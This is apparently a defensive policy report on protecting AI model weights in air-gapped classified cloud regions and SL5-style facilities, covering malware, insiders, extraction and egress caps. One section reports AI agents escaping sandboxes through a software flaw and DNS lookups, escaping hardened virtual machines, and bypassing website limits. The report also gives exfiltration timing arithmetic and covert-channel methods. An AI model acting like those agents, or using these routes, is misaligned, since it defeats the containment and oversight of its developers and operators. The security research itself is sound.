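Isolated networks do get infected. RAND cites the security company ESET, which identified 17 families of malware that used USB devices to reach air-gapped networks over 15 years. ESET suspected that states were behind all of them. Almost half ran automatically when someone plugged in the device, and many went unnoticed for years.

The best-known case is Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Yahoo News reported in 2019 that the attackers set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant. He reportedly plugged a USB device into either the control systems or an engineer's computer. The operation also attacked five of the plant's suppliers. The malware changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators saw normal readings, and outside analysts estimate that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. After researchers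 discovered Stuxnet in 2010, Microsoft patched the Windows flaws it had used, but the patches didn't address the risk of someone with access to the plant carrying malware inside.

In 2008, malware called agent.btz infected US military networks, including classified ones. RAND traces it to a USB device that someone found in a parking lot on a base in the Middle East. The program copied itself to other drives, which people then carried between computers, and tried to contact an outside server for instructions. Officials have not confirmed that it got any classified files out. The Defense Department banned thumb drives that November, spent more than a year cleaning its computers, and set up US Cyber Command partly in response. It allowed some approved drives again in 2010. The ban did not stop Chelsea Manning from copying classified files onto rewritable CDs.

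Stuxnet did not have to send data out of the network it infected, because its developers had programmed its actions in advance. Spyware like agent.btz does have to get data out, and so does a thief who wants model weights, which are harder to remove because they are so large. If malware hid 10 gigabytes on each drive that staff took out of the region, stealing a one-terabyte model would take 100 unnoticed trips.

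A region that disabled its USB ports and took in data only through a diode with filters would have blocked the route both infections took, but one that relies on hand-carried disks leaves it open.

### Covert channels and stray signals

In experiments, malware on isolated computers has sent data to a nearby receiver without a removable drive, using sound, light or weak radio waves. Most of these experiments reached between one and a few thousand bits per second, usually over a few meters.

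Covert channels threaten keys and passwords more than model weights. At 1,000 bits per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to send, but a 256-bit encryption key would take a quarter of a second. Even at one bit per second, the key would take only about four minutes.

An attacker can sometimes recover a cryptographic key without planting malware, by measuring a computer's power use or radio emissions while it works. RAND describes an experiment in which researchers did this from outside the room with $3,000 of equipment. A classified site makes the attack harder because strangers can't get close and specialists review the building for emissions.

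Those precautions don't help against another customer on the same hardware. In January 2024, researchers disclosed a flaw that let one program read another program's data from GPU memory, which might include weights. RAND considers AI accelerators more vulnerable to such leaks than older kinds of chip. Its experts disagreed sharply about how feasible side-channel attacks are in general, so a developer would be safer using accelerators that it doesn't share with other customers, if it can afford them.

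### Insiders and the organizations they work for

RAND's human intelligence category includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired. RAND's experts largely agreed that insiders are a major risk. Government vetting makes it harder to plant an agent in a classified region, and cleared staff face prosecution if they leak government secrets. But vetting doesn't limit what a trusted administrator can copy, as the Snowden case showed.

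Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or impossible. Moving a model into a classified region can raise that number, because the cloud provider's and the agency's administrators get access along with the developer's staff. Even if these administrators are better vetted than the average AI company employee, adding them may increase the total risk.

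RAND's list of attacks also includes pressure on a whole organization and access that the organization itself approves. Both matter here because the US government controls the networks around a classified region and sometimes the building. In assessing state attackers, RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is stealing weights in secret. A developer that trusts its own government can assume the same, but a developer that fears an order to hand over its weights is worse off inside the region, because the government can already reach a copy.

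### Compromised suppliers

In the SolarWinds hack, discovered in 2020, attackers hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software. RAND notes that the hack affected Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and the Pentagon. The code contacted its operators over the internet and waited for instructions. In a classified region, the code would have received no reply, so the attackers would have had to plan every step in advance for a network they had never seen.

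The isolation is a real obstacle to theft, but a well-informed state could overcome part of it. The region runs much the same software as the commercial cloud, so an attacker can study that software outside the region and rehearse the attack there.

Isolation gives less protection when the compromised product is part of the boundary. For decades, the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments. A customer could guard its machine perfectly and still reveal its messages, because the weakness was in the encryption. A hidden flaw in the encryption devices that link a region's distant sites could expose model weights in the same way.

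Building contractors are easier to attack than chip makers. Criminals reached the payment systems of the US retailer Target through its heating and cooling system and exposed the financial information of 110 million customers. A hall full of accelerators needs a great deal of cooling, and the computers that control the cooling need the same isolation as the servers.

### Physical entry

Armed guards, escorts and identity checks at a classified site would make it much harder for ordinary criminals to get in and steal or tamper with equipment. Commercial sites don't always keep them out. Robbers broke into a Chicago data center, overpowered the guard and took server equipment, the fourth break-in there in two years. At a bank in London, thieves posing as night cleaners attached devices that recorded what employees typed.

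A state's agents who got in could do more than steal drives. RAND says that skilled states can extract secrets even from chips designed to resist tampering, using methods such as freezing memory, disturbing a chip's clock and firing a laser at its circuits. Encryption therefore gives less protection if the thief also takes the device that holds the key. If a security module goes missing, the operator should assume the key is compromised and replace it immediately.

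RAND's most extreme case is a military takeover. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers entered data centers across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint. A foreign army is very unlikely to seize a data center in the United States, so for a classified region the risk is mainly to portable units near a battlefield.

### Copying a model through its answers

In model extraction, an attacker without access to the stored weights sends the model many carefully chosen queries and works out some of the weights from the answers. Researchers have used this method to recover one layer of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access. RAND's experts disagreed about whether an attacker could extract a whole model, with views ranging from easy to obviously infeasible.

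Distillation is more practical than extracting the weights. The attacker collects many answers and trains another model to imitate them, which can reproduce much of the original's ability without revealing its weights. A million answers of 750 words each take up about 4.5 gigabytes, less than half a percent of a one-terabyte model. A limit on outgoing data that would stop the weights might therefore let the answers through.

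Only cleared users can query a model inside a classified region, and they have to get its answers past export reviewers to take them out. This blocks outsiders almost completely. A cleared user could still collect answers without the developer noticing, but a thief would rarely bother if anyone can pay to use the same model or a newer one. Isolation therefore helps most with a specialized model that has no public version.

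### Sabotage

Much of a region's protection against theft comes from the difficulty of exporting terabytes. That difficulty doesn't stop a saboteur, who can damage a model or change what it does without exporting anything. Stuxnet succeeded on an isolated network, and malicious code in an accelerator driver could similarly introduce small errors into a model's calculations while every status screen looked normal.

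The region keeps out attackers trying to sabotage the model remotely, and staff can recompute the files' checksums every week to detect later tampering. But checksums and signatures don't reveal tampering that happened before the developer signed the files. Nevo points out that companies have a weak incentive to look for this, because a backdoor that a foreign state saves for wartime does them no harm in peacetime.

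Protection against sabotage can also conflict with protection against theft. An agency that relies on a model in a crisis will want spare copies in several places, so that a fire or a corrupted disk can't disable the model. The developer wants as few copies as possible, to limit the risk of theft. They could compromise by encrypting the spares and storing the key at a separate site, though the spares would then take longer to start.

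### The copy outside the region

RAND lists less secure copies as an attack route and describes how they led to thefts elsewhere. Attackers took Uber's user data from backups in a less protected system, and someone stole a laptop holding records on 17.5 million people from a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee. Security on the main database did not protect the copies in either case.

For a model with two copies, the chance that someone steals at least one is:

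P = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

- a is the chance that a thief takes the commercial copy in a given year.
- b is the chance that a thief takes the classified copy in the same year.

The formula holds only if the two thefts are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that a is 10% and b is 1%, which makes the total 10.9%. Making the classified copy impossible to steal would lower the total only to 10%, while halving the risk to the commercial copy would lower it to about 6%. A developer with a limited security budget should therefore usually spend it on the commercial copy first.

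By the same arithmetic, delivering a model to a classified region always adds some risk. The developer may accept that risk because it wants the contract, or because the agency would otherwise run the model somewhere less secure. But if the developer also sells the model to the public, it can't reasonably describe the delivery as a way to protect the model.

The case for isolation is stronger when a is zero, because the developer has no commercial copy. Even then, the developer has to account for training checkpoints, research copies and files that someone meant to delete. RAND warns that security teams may not know such copies exist. If a developer decides after training that a model is too dangerous to release, moving it into an air-gapped region would do little good until the developer had found all of these copies.

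### Ideas that travel without the weights

Much of what makes a model valuable is methods and know-how rather than the contents of any large file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier study to cover these. It cites an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, improvements in methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that pace has continued, a rival who stole two years of improvements would need about an eighth as much computing power to reach the same result.

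A good idea may fit into one sentence. Researchers remember it when they go home, write it in chat messages and mention it at conferences. Experts who took part in the study rated getting information through people as highly feasible for attackers at every level, from amateurs to leading states. They worried about accidental disclosure in conversation as well as deliberate spying.

A classified region that only serves a finished model does almost nothing to protect the methods used to develop it, because the people who developed those methods work elsewhere. If the developer also did its research inside the region, it could control documents and computers more tightly, but the researchers would still know the methods when they went home.

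Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalization, in which each person learns only the part of a method that their work requires, as already happens in classified programs. This is likely to hinder AI research more than it hinders guarding a file, because it restricts everyday conversation between colleagues, who often solve problems by comparing notes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a developer might protect its weights strictly and its ideas less so. That could be sensible for a company whose rivals will probably discover its methods within a year anyway.

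Someone who steals the weights can learn from them how the developer built the model, so protecting the weights also protects some of the developer's ideas.

### A model's own unintended actions

Isolation can also keep a model from acting on the outside world in ways its developer didn't intend. OpenAI (2026) reported that in July 2026, models in a test environment without direct internet access got out through a previously unknown software flaw and took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused training for two weeks and announced stronger controls in August.

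Those controls failed on September 20. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes an agent that was working on an information-search task and was not supposed to reach the internet. It could still look up website addresses through DNS, and it found a way to use those lookups to send questions to a public chatbot. *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (Forkast, 2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

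OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained in November. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that models that need to practice searching use a stored version of the web. The company also built a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the output also stops if that system breaks down.

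Anthropic made a similar change after less dramatic incidents. On October 9, it reported that Claude had submitted real forms on websites and worked around the sites' restrictions, both in tests and in internal use. Anthropic then cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

A classified region would probably have prevented the September incident. Its name service is separate from the public one, so a lookup for a public chatbot would have failed. The developers relied mainly on software settings to close their training environments, and OpenAI attributed the escape to a gap in its network restrictions. Where there is no physical connection, a wrong setting can't open a path out, but a misconfigured cross-domain guard or a forgotten connection still could.

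The delay before shutdown also matters for theft. A model or an intruder with an open 10-gigabit link could send out a one-terabyte set of weights in about 13 minutes, which may be less time than the monitors needed to raise the alarm in September. A shutdown that takes 35 seconds limits the loss to about 44 gigabytes, but only if someone notices the transfer immediately.

Inside the region, however, the model is still on a network. It may be able to reach agencies' databases and other systems on SIPRNet or JWICS, where an unintended action could do more harm than submitting a false form on a public website. The barriers between these systems are mostly software. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that when the company had its strongest models attack its containment, the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines and to communicate between tasks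 that were supposed to be separate. Classified regions also use virtual machines to separate customers. An agency that runs AI agents there needs to confine and monitor each one itself.

A network barrier doesn't control what people do with a model's answers. An analyst may put a false claim into a report, and a commander may act on it. A programmer may run code the model wrote without noticing a flaw in it, or send the code to the low side after an export reviewer has checked it only for classified information. A model could deliberately influence the outside world through such users without an internet connection. Agencies can reduce this risk by testing code in a sealed environment and having a second person check important conclusions against the original sources. Both take time, and users who trust the model will be tempted to skip them.

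### The effect on each attack

The table compares an air-gapped region with a well-run commercial data center. It assumes the region has no automated outward path except a guard that staff have set up correctly.

| Attack | Effect of isolation | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Direct intrusion from the internet | Stopped | Entry through a disk, an update or a computer on the classified network |
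| Use of a stolen password from outside | Stopped | Use by an accomplice or malware inside |
| A model reaching the internet by itself | Stopped | Influence through people who act on its answers |
| Malware on removable drives | Made costlier | Infection wherever staff still carry disks |
| Theft through a compromised supplier | Made costlier | Malware that follows instructions written in advance |
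| Planting an agent among the staff | Made costlier | A patient state whose agent passes the vetting |
| Physical entry | Made costlier | Theft by someone with permission to be there |
| Theft of keys through stray signals | Made costlier | Leaks between customers that share hardware |
| Copying the classified model through its answers | Made costlier | Collection by cleared users |
| Copying by a trusted administrator | Unchanged | Theft of the full weights on a drive |
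| Sabotage through a signed update | Unchanged | Damage that needs no way out |
| Theft of a copy outside the region | Unchanged | Theft of the same model from the easier target |
| Theft of algorithmic ideas | Unchanged | Leaks through conversation, messages and recruitment |
| Use of old software flaws by someone inside | Made worse | Attacks during the wait for a patch |
| Seizure or forced use by the host government | Made worse | Copying or continued use against the developer's wishes |
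| Misuse that the developer would have noticed | Made worse | Activity that appears only in the agency's logs |
| A model's unintended actions on classified systems | Made worse | Damage to sensitive data and military software |

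## Designs that borrow from classified regions to protect weights

A classified region keeps internet attackers away from a model but does little to stop a trusted administrator from copying the weights to a portable drive. Several groups have therefore borrowed the parts of a classified region that would help an AI developer, such as the air gap and the hardened building, and added barriers around the weights. The most detailed result is a draft standard for Security Level 5 (SL5), RAND's highest security level. RAND has also designed a smaller facility that only serves finished models. Two techniques from this work, a hardware limit on outgoing data and encryption that protects the weights while the model runs, could help without a full air gap.

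### The SL5 draft standard

The SL5 Task Force is a nonprofit group of security engineers who work with AI developers, data center operators and government specialists. It published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues want a system that could withstand an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and the support of a state's intelligence services.

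These designs are meant mainly for a developer whose models are close to automating its AI research. Such a company would get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could probably tolerate isolation too strict for a public chatbot.

The developer first decides which of its models are "covered", meaning capable enough to need this protection. Everyone who works with them uses the SL5 Network, which has no connection to any outside network but can span several sites, including offices in a city such as San Francisco. This network contains the Weight Enclaves, smaller networks that hold only the weights and the systems that need to read them. Each enclave is confined to one building. The operator may not connect two enclaves directly, so a full copy of a model has to travel between them on an encrypted drive.

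The SL5 design puts a second barrier around the weights in case an attacker gets past the first, whereas a classified region relies on one air gap around an entire network.

Inside an enclave, accelerators run only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write code interactively. Elsewhere on the SL5 Network, a model can write and run experiments that no person has fully reviewed, as long as they run in a confined environment. This should preserve much of the speed of automated research. Interpretability researchers would probably lose the most, because they need direct access to the weights and often work by making a small change and looking at the result.

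The buildings follow a subset of ICD 705, the construction standard for SCIFs. The servers in an enclave also sit in radio-shielded racks, so a signal would have to get through both the rack and the room. The developer's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the building, whereas a government official would have to accredit a SCIF.

Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in sequence, each from a different manufacturer, so a flaw in one company's device isn't enough to expose the data. But the two devices may use the same public-key algorithm, and a mathematical weakness in it, of the kind behind the NSA's December 2026 warning, could defeat both. A developer would be safer choosing devices that also use different algorithms.

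Staff fall into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary employees (SenL-1) to custodians of the weights (SenL-5). Everyone fills in a private version of the government's clearance questionnaire. The top two levels also require interviews with the person and their references. Two people must approve any operation on the weights, and one of them must be a custodian.

Only custodians may enter the hardened areas without an escort, and at least two must be present. Because every terminal on the SL5 Network has to be in a hardened area, a literal reading of this rule would require a developer to vet most of its researchers as custodians or have custodians escort them all day. A later version will probably have to relax the rule for offices without weights.

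### What the draft takes from Impact Level 6

The standard starts from the Defense Department's IL6 requirements for Secret data. The task force's online *SL5 Control Catalog* combines the IL6 controls with different selections and new requirements. It also has four optional sets of controls for developers that make further assumptions, for example that the AI model is an insider threat or that the construction firm can't be trusted. Two of these sets are still placeholders.

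Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. From IL6 it inherits the FedRAMP High baseline, the controls for national security systems and the overlay for classified information. Thiergart and colleagues add or tighten these protections:

- a second isolated network around the weights, with a hardware limit on how fast data can leave it;
- signatures on all code that runs on accelerators in the enclaves, including the small programs that perform individual calculations;
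- accelerators that block the host server from reading their memory, encrypt the data they exchange and resist physical tampering;
- hardened cable routes for all enclave traffic that leaves the protected area, even if it is encrypted, whereas ordinary SCIF rules require them only for unencrypted traffic;
- screening of all incoming data for content designed to manipulate a model;
- staff vetting based on access to weights instead of access to classified information.

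Most of these additions address attacks that an ordinary classified region does not prevent. The signing rule and the outgoing limit would hinder an administrator who tried to copy a model over the network, and the two-person rule would make it harder to walk out with a drive.

Current technology can't fully meet some of the requirements. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker from slipping manipulative content into training data. They still require screening, along with a separate staging area for all outside data and investment in better detection.

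They are also unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a leading state, even with two encryptors. Without such links, training across several sites would depend on couriers carrying drives. They suggest that reinforcement learning might tolerate this if the sites exchanged results once a day, but call the idea speculative.

The draft leaves many smaller questions open, including the size of the outgoing limit and how much shielding the racks need. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict the close staff monitoring that the draft calls for. Thiergart and colleagues also ask whether a company's certification of its own building gives meaningful assurance. Their doubt seems justified, because a security officer whose employer is falling behind a competitor would be under pressure to approve a building that isn't ready.

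### RAND's inference data center

Describing the task force's plans at a conference, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) said one open problem was whether a developer could keep serving a model at all under SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a building designed only to hold a trained model and answer requests, with no training on site.

The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, so that breaking into one doesn't give access to the rest. Data diodes make the connections between the parts one-way. The protocols that carry data across these connections are formally verified, meaning they are mathematically proven to follow their specification.

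Formal verification is practical only for small, stable components, so RAND keeps features to a minimum and fixes the software in advance. A proof also covers only what the specification describes, so it could show that a protocol never passes on a weights file, but it wouldn't rule out a technician removing a drive. Diodes are limited too, because an inference center needs an outward path for its answers, and a diode on that path would carry weights just as readily unless something else restricted what passed through.

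Comer and Young's presentation *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (March 2026) explains more of the reasoning behind this kind of facility. They used a method from safety engineering that starts with the losses an organization must avoid, before considering particular attacks. They listed each step in the data center's work and removed every step and feature it could do without. The resulting design, which they compare to a factory, has no networking, runs fixed software, takes in few physical supplies and keeps almost nobody on site. Its responses can be delayed, and it can go offline temporarily.

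Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has limited benefit. If they are right, that counts against converting an existing classified region into an SL5 facility, because such a region is a general-purpose cloud with dozens of services and many customers. Removing features would make the region safer for weights but less useful to the agencies that pay for it.

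RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access make its design unsuitable for general use, so it recommends the centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says operators can build them today with proven technologies, though it recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step. The individual technologies may well be proven, but nobody has yet shown that they work together to protect a frontier model.

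### The arithmetic of an egress cap

An egress cap is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Ryan Greenblatt argued for one in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Most secrets are small, but a model's weights are far larger than the answers it produces. A slow enough link could carry the answers and still take years to carry the weights, even if an attacker controlled every server behind it.

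Two formulas describe the trade-off:

T = W / c

n = c / b

- T is the time needed to send out the weights.
- W is their size in bits.
- c is the cap in bits per second.
- n is the number of tokens the link can carry each second.
- b is the number of bits per token.

One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, which would take 80 million seconds, or about 2.5 years, to send at 100 kilobits per second. A token chosen from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 17 bits without compression, so the same link can carry about 5,900 tokens per second, enough for about 120 people each reading 50 tokens per second.

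| Cap | Time for 1 terabyte to leave | Tokens per second | Readers at 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 5,900 | 120 |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 59,000 | 1,200 |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 590,000 | 12,000 |
| 170 megabits per second | 13 hours | 10 million | 200,000 |

The last row is roughly the scale of a popular public service. A cap has to allow for all the text the service sends, and a one-terabyte model takes up as much room as about 470 billion tokens of text. A thief could therefore send out the model in the time the cap allows for that many tokens. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates very roughly that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day, so a cap that allowed for that much text would let a thief take a one-terabyte model in about a day.

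Splitting the service among ten data centers, each with a tenth of the traffic and its own cap on outgoing data, would slow a thief who got into only one of them. A thief in all ten could copy a different tenth of the file from each and finish as quickly as if the service were not split. A larger model takes longer to steal in either case, because a ten-terabyte file takes ten times as long to copy as a one-terabyte file.

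Internal research needs far less bandwidth. A link at 100 kilobits per second carries about 500 million tokens a day, and most of a model's output never has to leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning before sending an answer, or sending out only a plan for an experiment and having a less capable model carry it out. If nine-tenths of the tokens were reasoning, removing them could let the same link support about 1,200 research agents instead of 120.

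Compression can improve the trade-off further, because text shrinks much more than weights do. Rinberg, Carrell, Henniger and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, used a language model to predict each token of a text and encoded the more probable tokens in fewer bits. A general model reduced a sample of real chatbot conversations to 18% of their original size. Small adapters trained on particular subjects brought this down to 9%, or 10% when software had to choose the adapter from the user's prompt alone. At 10%, the 13 hours in the last row of the table would become more than five days.

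Rinberg and colleagues also tried a more extreme method. A small model outside the barrier attempts a problem and then gets ten yes-or-no answers from a stronger model inside, so only ten bits leave. The small model's questions don't need to cross the barrier, because the stronger model can work them out from the prompt. A full answer to a competition mathematics problem would take about 18,000 bits.

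The method solved about 7% to 38% of the harder problems that only the strong model had solved at first. It did better on easier problems, but the small model improved nearly as much on those when it answered its own questions. The method is too unreliable for a public service, though a research group might use it for its most dangerous model if the group could check the results.

A thief could also compress the weights to half their precision, which would cut the 2.5 years to about 15 months but probably lose some quality. A thief who wants to stay hidden can't use the whole link, because legitimate users would notice if their answers stopped. Using a tenth of the capacity would extend the 2.5 years to 25. The cap therefore works best with monitoring, but it still limits the loss if the monitoring fails.

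A cap on outbound data limits only its volume, so it would not stop encryption keys or short research ideas from getting out. At 100 kilobits per second, sending out a million answers to train an imitation of the model would take only about four days. A developer that adopts a cap still has to guard its keys separately and watch for users who collect answers in bulk.

### Protecting weights from the host without a gap

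Encryption normally protects a file while it is stored or moving. The machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an administrator with enough control could then copy them from memory. Confidential computing closes this opening with a trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, which is a part of the hardware that even the machine's operating system can't read. (It is a feature of a chip, unlike the SL5 draft's Weight Enclave, which is a whole network.)

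Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how a developer could use one to run its model on someone else's machines:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the encrypted files to the host.
2. The host starts the serving program in a secure enclave, and the hardware computes a fingerprint of the program.
3. The hardware signs a statement containing this fingerprint, a process called attestation.
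4. A key service checks the statement. If the program is the approved one, the service sends the decryption key in a form that only the enclave can open.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights and runs the model. The host sees only encrypted data.

This would help a developer in any classified region, especially in a customer-run cloud. In NVIDIA's published reference design for such cases, the developer keeps control of the weights and never sees the customer's prompts.

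An air gap complicates the fourth step. An enclave in a classified region can't contact a key service on the internet, so the service has to run inside the region. If the agency or the provider runs it, they can change its rules and release the key to themselves. If the developer's cleared staff run it, the developer can disable the model by refusing to release the key after a restart. The Defense Department might not accept that after its dispute with Anthropic over who controls a deployed model.

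The protection slows the model only slightly. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports a throughput loss of 1% to 7.5% for a 397-billion-parameter model on the company's Blackwell Ultra chips. NVIDIA sells the chips and tested only one model, but even twice that loss would be worth accepting to keep a trillion-parameter model away from the host's administrators.

The limits of the hardware matter more:

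- NVIDIA supports the feature across up to eight GPUs with encrypted links between them. That may be enough to serve one copy of a model of a terabyte or so, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands.
- Blackwell relies on a second secure enclave in the server's main processor, so a flaw there could expose the weights too. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that protect themselves.
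- Manufacturers don't promise that the chips will withstand someone who attacks them physically, which is what a foreign intelligence service with an agent in the building might do.
- An attacker who controls the host may be able to combine several approved operations into one that leaks the weights. The signature on each operation would still be valid.
- Not every accelerator has the feature. Jang, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, writes that Google's TPUs don't yet support it, and that weights are only as safe as the least secure chip they run on. This matters to Anthropic, which uses chips from Google, Amazon and NVIDIA.

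Closing most of these gaps requires changes to the chips, which take years. A developer therefore has to tell manufacturers what it needs while they are still designing the next generation.

Flaws in software or key management can also undo the protection. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's example, someone who takes over a developer's cloud administrator account edits the key service's policy and decrypts the weights without attacking the hardware. At SL4 and SL5, the key therefore has to originate in the enclave and never leave it. The enclave's code also needs an audit, and both the host and the developer should be able to rebuild the program from its source to confirm that nobody has added anything.

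AI security specialists consider the remaining work important. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research to rank the field's priorities. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights came eighth. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells AI security services, but the participants did the ranking.

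### How the designs compare with an existing region

| Design | What it mainly protects | Cost to research speed | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing classified region | Government data | Low if it only serves a model; high if the developer trains there | In use since 2014 |
| SL5 draft standard | Weights, research code, and the model's inputs and outputs | Probably high; nobody has published measurements | Early draft; prototype planned |
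| RAND's inference data center | A finished model and its users' data | Low, because research happens elsewhere | Design that still needs a prototype |
| Egress cap | Weights, against theft over a network | Low for text-based research; too strict for mass service | Simple technology; Anthropic already limits egress |
| Confidential computing | Weights and prompts, against the host | A few percent of throughput | On sale, with gaps against physical attack |

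The existing region is the only complete facility in the table that operates today. The SL5 draft comes closest to what a developer needs but would disrupt the developer's work the most. RAND's inference center would disrupt research less, but the training site and every copy of the weights there would need other defenses.

A developer that wants better protection in a classified region now could add the measures in the last two rows of the table without constructing a new building. Confidential computing would keep the provider's administrators from reading the weights, and a cap on data leaving the servers that hold them would slow a theft if the enclave failed. The cap would have to sit between those servers and the rest of the region, because other customers need to move large files.

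### Whether developers will accept the isolation

The task force wants developers to have the option, by 2028 or 2029, of switching to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It doesn't ask them to switch immediately. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the default path, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI has begun to automate AI research. A company that waited until then to order a shielded building and new kinds of chips could be years late.

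Nevo makes a similar argument for government action. He argues that preparing the tools doesn't slow anyone down, because a company can keep working normally until it needs them. He would begin with small government-backed pilots that serve models but don't train them. These could host government work and a model found after training to need exceptional security. Full-size SL5 facilities would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these and run them with private partners, as it does with the national laboratories.

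Nevo doubts that companies will do this on their own, because a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. Skeptics go further and expect developers to reject both the isolation and the supply-chain rules, however sound the reasons for them. In their experience, organizations that ask for very high assurance often refuse the measures it requires, then adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. Some also doubt that any measures could protect a file in daily use for two years if a major state made stealing it a top priority.

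The advocates accept part of this. Thiergart said in 2025 that government clearances were too slow for AI companies, that strict compartments would reduce productivity too much, and that leading engineers wouldn't move to the desert to work beside a data center. The draft standard addresses these problems with private vetting and secure offices in cities. Those offices depend on the long-distance links whose security the task force itself questions, so the draft gives up some security to make isolation tolerable.

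Estimates of how much an air gap would slow researchers are still guesses. The SL5 Task Force planned to build a prototype data center with frontier developers in 2026 and measure researchers' productivity under an air gap, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page for applicants to a research program. A 10% loss would suggest that the skeptics were too pessimistic. If researchers worked at half speed, few companies would accept the isolation unless a government required it of their competitors too.

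Official standards are at an early stage. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. NIST's draft analysis from July 2026 responds with basic recommendations, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The same month, NIST (2026) held a workshop whose agenda included the SL5 overlay and a RAND standard for SL3. Developers may well adopt the SL3 standard sooner, because it should require less of them.

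Developers have committed to much less than SL5. Nevo reviewed their public plans in August 2025:

- Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. That level doesn't cover criminal syndicates or insiders.
- OpenAI made no commitment to specific security measures or benchmarks, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

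Both companies may have changed their plans since. Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a former one from Google DeepMind, contributed to the SL5 draft, but Thiergart and colleagues note that being listed as a contributor doesn't imply endorsement.

Developers' actual practice is somewhat more encouraging. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that Anthropic already limits egress to defend against weight theft. OpenAI decided to cut live internet access from its frontier training. This seems to isolate the training jobs and not the people who work on them, so it is much less demanding than the SL5 Network. But it shows that a leading developer will give up some connectivity after a serious incident, even while competing with others.
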